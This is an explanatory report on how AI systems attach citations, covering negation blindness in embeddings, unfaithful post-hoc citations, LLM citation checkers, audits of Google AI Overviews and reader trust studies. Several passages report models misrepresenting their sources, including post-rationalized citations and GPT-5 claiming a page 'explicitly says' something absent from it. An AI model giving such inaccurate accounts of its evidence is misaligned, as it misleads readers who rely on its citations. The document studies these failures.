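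Embeddings should do better, because they are supposed to represent meaning and not just words. Programs usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The word-counting formula is a special case, in which each list records the words that a sentence contains. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the two polar bear sentences that agree, and then compared the first with a negated version of itself. The table gives the scores from five of the nine embedding models.

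| Embedding model | Two sentences that agree | A sentence and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine models scored the negation as more similar than the agreeing sentence, and the ninth scored the two equally. People had rated the agreeing sentences 0.96 out of 1 for similarity.

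Cao also tested the embedding models on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the two sentences in a pair had little in common, the models placed the first closer to its own negation than to the second in 99% of cases. The share fell to 52% for pairs that people considered roughly equivalent and to about 23% for the most similar pairs, so the models usually place a sentence nearer to a close restatement than to its negation.

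When a program looks for a passage to cite for a sentence, most of the candidates are about something else, so the passage that the sentence contradicts will nearly always rank above them. The main exception is a document that sets out a view in order to reject it. Such a document contains a passage that closely matches the model's reversed claim, so the program may cite the rejected argument instead.

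*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. MPNet, a widely used embedding model, scored "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). The researchers also used a search test in which each pair of contrasting questions comes with two documents, one for each question. MPNet ranked the documents correctly for both questions in 8% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

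Extra training on negated and hedged sentences raised that figure to 41% and lowered the "hoax" score to 0.39. But MPNet's average score on general search tests fell from 43 to 36. A developer who uses one embedding model both to find documents and to attach citations may therefore have to accept worse results on one task to improve the other.

Newer embedding models have not solved the problem. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tests how well more than 25 of them tell consistent statements from contradictory ones. The best, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, was right in 74% of cases overall and 57% of those where the contradictory statement was worded very similarly. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was right in 39% overall.

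Contradictory passages can also crowd useful ones out of search results. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to six test collections. The share of needed topics covered by the top 20 results fell by 5 to 27 percentage points, depending on the collection and the search method. Coverage fell with both keyword and embedding search. Adding any similar documents would probably cause some loss, so negation may not account for the whole drop.

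The tests in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) suggest that these results come from differences in wording, and that embeddings do not ignore negation altogether. People usually deny a claim by repeating it with a "not" but restate it in new words, so ordinary comparisons mix up the change in meaning with the change in wording. In these comparisons, reversing a sentence changed its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 cases. When the researchers balanced the number of shared words, reversing a sentence changed its embedding more than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

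So embeddings do reflect negation, but in ordinary text shared wording usually has a larger effect. This matters for citations because a model that answers from a document often reuses the document's words. None of these studies measured which passages real products attach to reversed sentences, and a product that matches passages with a language model may behave differently from one that uses embeddings.

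The match is correct in the sense that it leads readers to the passage they need to check the reversed sentence. But that passage contradicts the sentence, and the citation presents it as support.

### Support and faithfulness

A citation can fail in two ways. Citation support is whether the cited passage backs the sentence, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. Citation faithfulness is whether the model used that passage to produce the sentence. Under their formal definition, a citation is faithful only if the passage supports the claim and helped cause the model to make it. Treating support and faithfulness as separate questions gives four combinations, shown here for an answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

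| | The passage supports the sentence | The passage doesn't support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the passage | It took the answer from a passage that names Berlin as the capital | It drew on a related passage that doesn't contain the answer |
| The model didn't use the passage | It answered from trained knowledge and cited a passage that agrees | It answered from trained knowledge and cited a passage on Berlin's nightlife |

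The bottom row contains post-rationalized citations, which a model attaches to a statement it reached without using the cited passage. When the passage happens to agree with the statement, the reader sees the same sentence and citation as in the ideal case.

A reversal belongs in the right-hand column, but it can fall in either row. If a model reads the holding in *Robers* and drops the "not", it has used the passage but contradicted it. If it writes the sentence from trained knowledge and then cites the closest passage, the citation is post-rationalized. Wallat and colleagues give an example of an incorrect citation that is close to the second case. One of the retrieved documents names Bonn as Germany's capital, and the model answers Berlin from memory. If it cites that document, its answer is correct but reverses what the document says.

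A test of faithfulness alone would therefore miss some reversals, because a model can use a passage and still misstate it. A test of support can also miss some if the grader sees only the cited passage and the rest of the document contradicts it.

### Citations that follow a few words

A reader can judge support by comparing the sentence with the passage, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a few stray words in an irrelevant passage shouldn't change what a model cites. They asked Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model specially trained to cite sources, to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Then they added a phrase from each answer to the end of another passage and asked again.

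In one case, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage.

The researchers counted only new answers that repeated the original phrase. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question, in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract presents the 57% figure as a share of citations that are unfaithful, but it measures how often an added phrase attracted a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

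The model may also have actually used the altered passage for some of those citations. When the researchers supplied only that passage, the model still produced the phrase in 14–21% of the cases they rechecked. When they supplied the passages it had originally cited, it did so in at least 30%.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*). The model answered from five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one example, it named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

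Their control asks how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. They subtract that rate from the rate with the words:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

In the main test, they added the words to a passage that the model hadn't cited. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input, and at temperature zero the model gives its original answer again. When they used passages from unrelated questions, they had to run the control, and the model cited those passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

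The control mattered most when the researchers added words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. They had picked these passages for being cited, so the rate without the added words was 100% if they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. With the added words it was 79–90%, which would look alarming without the control. When they counted only citations for the original claim, the added words had an effect of 11–20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues had also counted only citations for the original phrase, so citations for other sentences don't explain their 55%.

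| Source of the questions | Claims tested | Citation moved to the altered passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 14.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 371 | 14.0 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 9.1 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 864 | 2.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits the first two sets, but QAMPARI's rate is closer to one in 11, and the rate for web pages is about one in 35. All these rates are well below Wallat and colleagues' 57%, but the two studies used different models and different citation rules. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the others, while Qwen had to give up its original citation to cite the altered passage.

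The word "unfaithful" is also open to dispute. After the change, the cited passage does contain words from the answer, and the instructions told the model to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following those instructions, and they haven't checked the flagged cases by hand. Still, the experiment shows that four words can redirect a citation even when a better source is available. A passage that denies a claim already contains most of the claim's words, so it may attract citations in the same way, though neither study tested such passages.

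### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to answer correctly also teaches it to cite the passages it used. They studied three search agents, which are models trained to look up information and reason about it in several steps. Other researchers had made all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer.

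Two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, followed the added words about as often as the original model. The differences ranged from 1.6 points lower to 4.3 points higher, and none was statistically significant. The third, R-Search, followed them more often than the original model on all four sets of questions, but only the 3.0-point increase on web pages was significant.

The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The agents also had to answer from five passages chosen for them, although they had been trained to search for their own, so they might cite differently in normal use. Still, the result is what one would expect from the reward, since an agent that answers correctly gets full marks even if it cites a passage it didn't use.

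### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B as it either added a citation to a short answer or left it out. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of similar structure about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

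After the answer, the model could either open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the difference between its scores for these two tokens. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and calculated how much of the difference between the runs this restored:

share restored = (d_copied − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant)

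Suppose the score for the bracket minus the score for the full stop is +2 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one. If copying the output of one attention head raises the −3 to −1, that head restores 2/5, or 40%, of the preference for citing.

In the first layer, the model added information to its internal values for "Uganda" in the document, and that information then reached the matching name in the question. Copying the values for the question's "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Attention heads and feed-forward parts in the middle layers added to the effect, and later layers turned it into a preference for the bracket. Disrupting one middle-layer head removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single head could restore most of it.

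Van Dort and Heuss expected the internal values for the answer, "Kampala", to be among the strongest influences on a faithful citation, but they were not. The researchers infer that the decision to cite may happen in parallel with producing the answer instead of following from it.

They also showed that these components affect what the model writes. Strengthening them by 20% made the model add over 90% of the citations it had previously left out. Weakening another group of components by 40% made it drop nine of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%. This suggests that the components play some part in harder tasks, but strengthening them doesn't make the citations reliable.

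The researchers studied one small model, and their main analysis used single-sentence documents. Their measure can't always distinguish a stronger tendency to cite from a weaker tendency to end the sentence. They also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the answer and the citation come from separate processes.

If a model decides what to cite by matching names, it might cite "Kampala is not the capital of Uganda" as readily as the original sentence, since both contain the name in the question. The experiment can't confirm this because its irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so none contradicted the answer.

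## What a citation check catches and what it misses

A reader or a program can check citations however the system attached them, but quick checks don't catch reversals. A reversed sentence usually cites the right page of a real source on the right subject, so it fails only when someone compares its claim with the passage. Sometimes the passage is misleading on its own, and the reader has to check the rest of the document.

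### From an existing source to the whole document

The table applies five checks, from shallowest to deepest, to the Westlaw tool's reversed statement about *Robers*. The result depends on whether the citation leads to the Court's holding or to the defendant's argument.

| Check | Citation leads to the holding | Citation leads to Robers' argument |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Passes | Passes |
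| The pointer leads to the page with the cited text | Passes | Passes |
| The passage is on the topic | Passes | Passes |
| The passage supports the claim | Fails | May pass |
| The document as a whole supports the claim | Fails | Fails |

The presence of a source is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial retrieval systems, 98% of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai cited sources. Google's Gemini attached retrieved passages to practically every answer, right or wrong. Wrong answers with sources were rare, at about 2% of all answers, but a reader couldn't spot them just by checking whether a source was cited.

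Reading the cited passage isn't always enough either. The defendant's argument in *Robers* at least opens with "In his view", but other documents give no such warning. Suppose a city council's report contains these two paragraphs, invented for this example:

> Closing the night clinic would save the city $2 million a year. Its patients could use the emergency department at the general hospital, which has enough beds. The consultants reached these conclusions from figures for 2019. On current figures, the general hospital has no spare beds, and the closure would cost more than it saved.

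A model writes, "According to the report, closing the clinic would save $2 million a year," and cites the report's first paragraph. Anyone who reads only that paragraph will approve the citation. But the report explains in its second paragraph that the first gave the consultants' view, which it rejects, so the model's sentence reverses the report's position. A tool that displays the cited text beside the claim would show the reader only the first paragraph.

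### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers often summarize how well an answer's citations support it with two numbers:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need a citation

Citation precision falls when an answer cites sources that don't help support its claims, and citation recall falls when it leaves claims without support. According to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026), the 2023 benchmark ALCE introduced versions of both measures that an entailment checker can compute.

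Citation precision and recall don't measure how serious an error is. Suppose two answers about a medicine's leaflet each make ten claims with one citation per claim, and the leaflet supports nine of the ten. The tenth claim in one answer is that patients may drink alcohol with the medicine, which the leaflet forbids. The tenth claim in the other is that the tablets are made in Ireland, which the leaflet doesn't mention. Both answers score 90% on precision and recall, although the first error could put a patient in the hospital.

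| Tenth claim | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unsupported | 90 | 90 |
| Reversed, citing the passage it contradicts | 90 | 90 |
| Reversed, with no citation | 100 | 90 |
| Reversed, citing a passage that the document later rejects | 100 | 100 |

The third row shows how a developer could raise precision without correcting anything. If software deletes the citation from the reversed claim, all nine remaining citations support their claims. The last row assumes that the grader sees only the cited passage.

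A separate count of contradicted claims would distinguish the two answers, since one in ten claims is contradicted in the first and none in the second. That requires a checker with at least three verdicts, and many studies use only two or report only the share of supported claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2023 finding by Nelson Liu and colleagues that sources fully supported only about half of the sentences from AI search engines. That figure doesn't show how many of the other sentences contradicted their sources.

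*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) is one of the few papers that count contradictory citations separately from irrelevant ones. The researchers reviewed 234 answers from a system built on Vicuna-13B, a small early model that received three passages per question. The cited evidence supported the answer in 44.4% of cases, partly supported it in 24.8%, was irrelevant in 12.0% and contradicted it in 10.7%. The remaining answers had other problems, such as being incomplete. Current models are far better, so 10.7% is a poor estimate of today's error rate. But the results show that contradiction can be nearly as common as irrelevance, which a single score for support would hide.

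### Wrong cases and wrong pages

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to another model. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how well models do it on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, plus the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim. If the citation gave no page, the model received the whole document.

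Verma created errors of increasing difficulty by changing real citations. The easiest errors replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. For court opinions, a harder version used another case cited nearby in the same document. The hardest errors kept the right case and changed only the page number.

The test covered 13 models, one of them in two settings. They caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases and 74–93% of the cases cited nearby. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. The table shows some of the results for court opinions.

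| Court opinions (%) | Unrelated case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citation wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 44.3 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-4o's first place is misleading because it also rejected more than a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely rejected a valid citation but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages.

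Verma attributes the misses to models accepting a page because it is on the right topic. One opinion cited page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number to 371, where the court describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" that a court must consider a misrepresentation in its context, although the page contains no such statement.

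GPT-5 invented support like this in about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. Many of the test sentences quoted the cited case word for word. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for one of these, the quotation was missing from the page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have shown with almost no effort.

Verma then told the models to look for quoted words on the page, to ignore similarity of topic alone, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. On court opinions, the models then caught a larger share of wrong pages, by 10–28 percentage points, but false alarms also rose by 1–25 points. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more skeptical without making them more selective.

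Suppose five of 100 citations in a draft point to the wrong page. With the original instructions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch about three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 valid citations. With the stricter instructions, it would catch about four and wrongly flag about 19, so a smaller share of its warnings would be correct. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only exception on court opinions. The stricter instructions raised its detection rate for wrong pages by 15 percentage points and its false alarm rate by one point, which made its warnings slightly more reliable.

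Even a perfect checker would score below 100% here, because some altered citations may still support the claim by chance. Legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

Most of these wrong pages fail to support the claim but don't contradict it, so the results don't measure how often a check catches reversals. A reversal might be harder to catch, because the cited page addresses exactly the right question, which gives a checker that judges by topic even more reason to accept it. It might also be easier, because the checker can find the contradiction on the page instead of having to notice that a statement is missing. Verma's preliminary experiments with cases that criticize or distinguish one another suggest that such closely related sources may be harder for models than wrong pages.

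### Correct answers with the wrong evidence

Verma's models checked citations that people had written. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models point to the right place when they write their own citations. It used 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 41 pages. A model had to answer each question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that contained the evidence.

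To decide which evidence mattered, the researchers used software to hide one element at a time from a strong model. If the model could no longer answer, they counted that element as crucial. They also discarded questions that one model could answer without any document, which makes it less likely that the other models answered from trained knowledge.

Their main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives credit only if both the answer and the cited region are correct. The table compares it with the ordinary grade for the answer alone.

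| Score out of 100 | Answer alone | Answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers of the 20 models but came third on the strict measure. The first column is an average grade, so the difference between the two columns isn't exactly the share of right answers with wrong evidence. *CiteVQA* calls a right answer with wrong evidence an "attribution hallucination", and *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) defines its rate as the fraction of correct answers that don't cite appropriate evidence.

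Some models may have identified the right paragraph but drawn the box in the wrong place. That could help explain why Qwen3.6-Plus answered so well and cited so badly, but it isn't the full explanation, because many models also chose the wrong page. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*, a news article on the study, reports page accuracy of over 87% for the Gemini 3 models and just under 58% for Qwen3-VL-235B. When the researchers gave a smaller Qwen model only the relevant pages or document, its score rose by over 13 points, so much of its difficulty was in finding the right place.

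Gemini's lead may come partly from how the test was built. Ma and colleagues used models such as Gemini 3 Flash to find the evidence for it, which may have favored models that look for evidence in a similar way.

The strict measure gives a reversed answer no credit because it differs from the reference answer. An unsupported answer also gets no credit, so the score doesn't distinguish the two. A user with a new document has no reference answer. "Precision" also has a different meaning on this test: the number of annotated elements that the model's boxes hit, divided by the number of boxes. A model that points to the right paragraph but states the opposite of it therefore gets full marks for precision.

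### Google's AI Overviews

The closest thing to a reversal rate for a product in everyday use comes from an audit of AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google places above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into single facts and compare each fact with the full text of every page the overview cited.

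| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6 |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4 |
| "Omitted": no cited page contains it | 7.0 |
| "Incorrect": a cited page contradicts it | 2.7 |
| "Ambiguous": the cited pages disagree | 1.4 |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call inconsistent with the cited pages. The 7.0% row covers unsupported claims, and the 2.7% row covers claims close to what this report calls reversals. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the mission would not "even go into lunar orbit" and would loop around the Moon instead.

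The audit found that 2.7% of claims were contradicted. Because an overview makes about 13 claims on average, that came to 2,609 contradicted claims in 7,491 overviews, or about one for every three overviews. Some overviews may have contained several, so the share with at least one could be smaller.

Some of these contradictions come from the timing of the check, not from Google's mistakes. For weather searches, an overview may show live figures from Google's data feed. Xu and colleagues often saved the cited pages hours or days later, after the temperatures on them had changed, so the checker marked accurate figures as omitted or incorrect. Only 48% of claims in the "Climate" category passed.

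The researchers also couldn't read the pages that some overviews cited on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the inconsistent share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The unread pages would matter more for omitted claims than for contradicted ones, because a video that supports a claim doesn't remove the claim's conflict with another cited page.

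Two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98, including all 20 marked "incorrect". A perfect result on 20 cases is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%. The sample included only 20 of the 82,933 claims that the checker marked as clearly supported, too few to show how many contradictions it missed.

Google has argued that basing overviews on retrieved pages makes them less prone to hallucination than other systems. The audit partly supports this, since most claims matched their sources. Citing more credible sources probably wouldn't fix the claims that didn't match, because Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the cited pages and how faithfully the overviews reported them.

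### Medical questions and a strict checker

In that audit, health was the best category, with 94.8% of claims consistent with the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker support in September 2026. The researchers searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and checked the resulting overviews with HallOumi, a model that labels statements as supported or unsupported.

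The researchers could check only about half of the 24,060 statements. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational remarks or statements whose cited page they couldn't read. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the checked statements as supported.

HallOumi turned out to be stricter than people. Human coders reviewed 100 statements and considered 67 of them supported, but HallOumi had accepted only 51 of those. It had also accepted three of the 33 that the coders considered unsupported. These counts make it possible to correct the overall rate. If a share s of all the checked statements really has support, HallOumi should accept a share of

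(51/67) · s + (3/33) · (1 − s)

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives s ≈ 0.567, which matches the corrected rate of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. The 95% interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 human judgments.

Even the upper end of that interval is far below 94.8%. The questions were harder, averaging 44 words, and many required clinical knowledge. Xu and colleagues checked single facts against every page an overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked longer statements, averaging about 41 words, against the pages cited for them. A statement of that length could contain several facts. If each of three facts has an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, all three are supported only about 70% of the time. The checkers also differed, so we can't tell from the two audits whether overviews got worse between April and September.

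HallOumi's two labels don't distinguish a statement the source contradicts from one it never mentions. In the paper's example, which is of the second kind, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, although none of the cited pages said to do this. The 43% of checked statements without support therefore can't be read as a reversal rate.

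Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews' medical accuracy against lists of points that doctors had written, and found practically no correlation between the grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews without any citations did about as well as those with them. One possible reason is that the model answers from trained knowledge and the system finds citations afterwards. The audit can't confirm this, because it measured citation support and not citation faithfulness.

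### Evidence about the wrong drug

A passage can contain everything in a claim except its subject. Suppose a doctor asks about a new drug, and the system retrieves a trial of an older one. The trial report contains the sentence "The drug reduced relapses by a third", and the model repeats this about the new drug and cites the report. Because the sentence doesn't name the drug, a checker that sees only that sentence will find that it matches the claim.

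Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied this failure in systems that answer clinical questions from retrieved documents. They report that an answer with this error can pass every automated check, with real citations and almost perfect faithfulness scores, because each claim comes from a document. Under the conditions most likely to provoke the error, 13 models made it at rates between 8% and 87%. Specialized medical models were no safer, with rates up to 86.7%.

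Those rates show how badly models can fail but don't measure how often they fail in use. In a working system, the researchers found the error in 7.8% of answers about 740 drug-disease pairs and in 13.6% of answers about recently approved drugs. When they removed the clinical evidence about particular drugs from the retrieved documents, the models stopped borrowing it and made up claims instead.

Most errors of this kind are probably unsupported claims, because a trial of one drug usually doesn't show what another drug does. If the same document also reports that the other drug failed, the answer is a reversal. In both cases, the checker has to identify which drug the evidence concerns. Caruzzo and colleagues added this as a separate step, which caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97% of its warnings were correct.

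### Scores that don't carry over

A developer automating these checks has to choose a scorer, and one that does well on one set of documents may not do well on another. Ding and colleagues compared eight automatic scorers with human judgments of whether evidence supported a sentence. They rated each scorer by its AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

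| AUROC | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | VitaminC (short edited claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The general entailment model was the best scorer on AttributedQA but barely beat guessing on LFQA. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, was the best on LFQA and mediocre on AttributedQA. Longer answers alone don't explain the change, because the entailment model was the best again on HAGRID, which also has long answers. Letting the model process twice as much text at once didn't help. Not all entailment models did this badly on LFQA, since another one, trained on fact-checking data, scored 0.72.

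Ding and colleagues measured the cost of a bad choice as regret:

regret = AUROC of the best scorer on a dataset − AUROC of the chosen scorer

Choosing the general entailment model for LFQA gives a regret of 0.38, the gap between the best scorer's 0.91 and its own 0.53. The researchers also tested picking the scorer with the best average on the other datasets and using it on a new one, which gave an average regret of 0.172. Using MiniCheck everywhere reduced that to 0.044, although it wasn't the best scorer on every dataset. A large language model instructed to judge support avoided the entailment model's sharp drop on LFQA, but it wasn't always the best either, cost about 100 times as much, and could give different verdicts on the same sentence.

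Even a high AUROC on the right documents can hide a failure to detect reversals. Suppose reversals make up 10% of the sentences that lack support, and the other 90% are about something else. A scorer that ranks all the off-topic sentences below the supported ones, but every reversal above them, gets

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Of these datasets, VitaminC comes closest to testing for reversals, because changing a few words in one of its claims can change whether the evidence supports it. BERTScore, which had the highest score on LFQA, scored 0.60 on VitaminC, not far above guessing.

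## What citations do to readers, and the work of checking

When automatic checks miss a reversal, only a reader who compares the sentence with its source can catch it. Citations show readers where to look, but they also make people trust the answer more. In the best experiment on the subject, participants looked at the citations for fewer than one in ten answers.

### Trust in cited answers

In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own for a study by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). GPT-4 wrote the answers, which software cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers after the text, and could hover over a number to see the web address. Some participants got links from a Google search on the answer, while others got links taken from other people's questions, which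 usually had nothing to do with the answer.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and four more made no significant difference.

According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the detailed results support this only weakly. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar factors, answers with relevant citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers with none. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, which is only about 0.13 points above answers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, although a trusting person may give ten high ones, so all these differences are less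 certain than they look.

A sentence that reverses its source usually links to a page on the right subject, the kind of citation that raised trust most in the experiment. The experiment didn't test false answers, so it can't show how much a citation makes readers more likely to believe a reversal. But the software took the relevant links straight from the search results without checking that the pages supported the answers, and participants couldn't have told from the web addresses alone whether they did.

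Participants also gave higher ratings to answers on political questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that people phrase such questions to fit what they already believe. If so, readers may be slow to suspect a reversal that replaces a document's unusual finding with the familiar view.

### How often people look

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one. But participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Holding the mouse over a citation number counted as a check, even if the participant didn't open the page, so the share of answers that people compared with the source was probably lower.

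Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. With five numbers on screen, some people may have moved the mouse over one by accident.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or checking may have lowered their trust. An odd-sounding answer could also have prompted both the check and the low rating. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right, because participants could check before rating. Their trust in later answers didn't change significantly after a check, even when the link was random, which is slight evidence against the idea that checking lowers trust. But with only 193 checks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A better experiment would randomly assign some participants to check citations.

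Researchers often don't check citations either. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the respondents who write papers, 41.5% admitted copying reference details without checking them, and 76.7% of those who review papers didn't check references thoroughly. About three-quarters of all respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors. The survey is small and self-reported, but respondents probably didn't exaggerate their own carelessness.

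That study concerns references that don't exist or that nobody can trace, not reversals. Its software flagged 2,530 suspicious citations in 56,381 papers, and 16 people took about a month to verify them by hand. If they had worked full time, that would be about eight citations per person per day. These were difficult cases, but the team only had to establish whether each source existed, not whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

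### Passages, explanations and the full text

Some tools try to speed up checking by showing evidence next to the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two such tools with the document alone. They had 162 members of the US public each judge 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had used a model to write plausible errors, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

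One group could open the full article as a PDF. Two other groups could not. One of them saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the other saw a model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted as correct (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
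| Wrong answers caught (%, calculated) | 74 | 81 | 40 |

Both aids saved time, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. But people with explanations accepted nearly everything, including most of the wrong answers. The researchers report that this group caught significantly fewer errors than the others and show the rates in a graph. The last row of the table estimates those rates from the two rows above it. If 30% of the answers are wrong and participants catch a share w of them, then

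correct judgments − acceptances = 0.3 · (2w − 1)

because the correct answers that people accepted count in both figures and cancel out. For the group with explanations, the difference is 80.8% − 86.5% = −5.7%, which gives w ≈ 0.40.

Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but the researchers had instructed that model to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes disagreed with the answer anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might help more, so the result applies best to tools that justify answers they have already given.

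The wrong answers included contradictions and unsupported claims, so the 74%, 81% and 40% aren't detection rates for reversals. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had opened the evidence for too few answers or none, so readers who never open it will catch far fewer errors.

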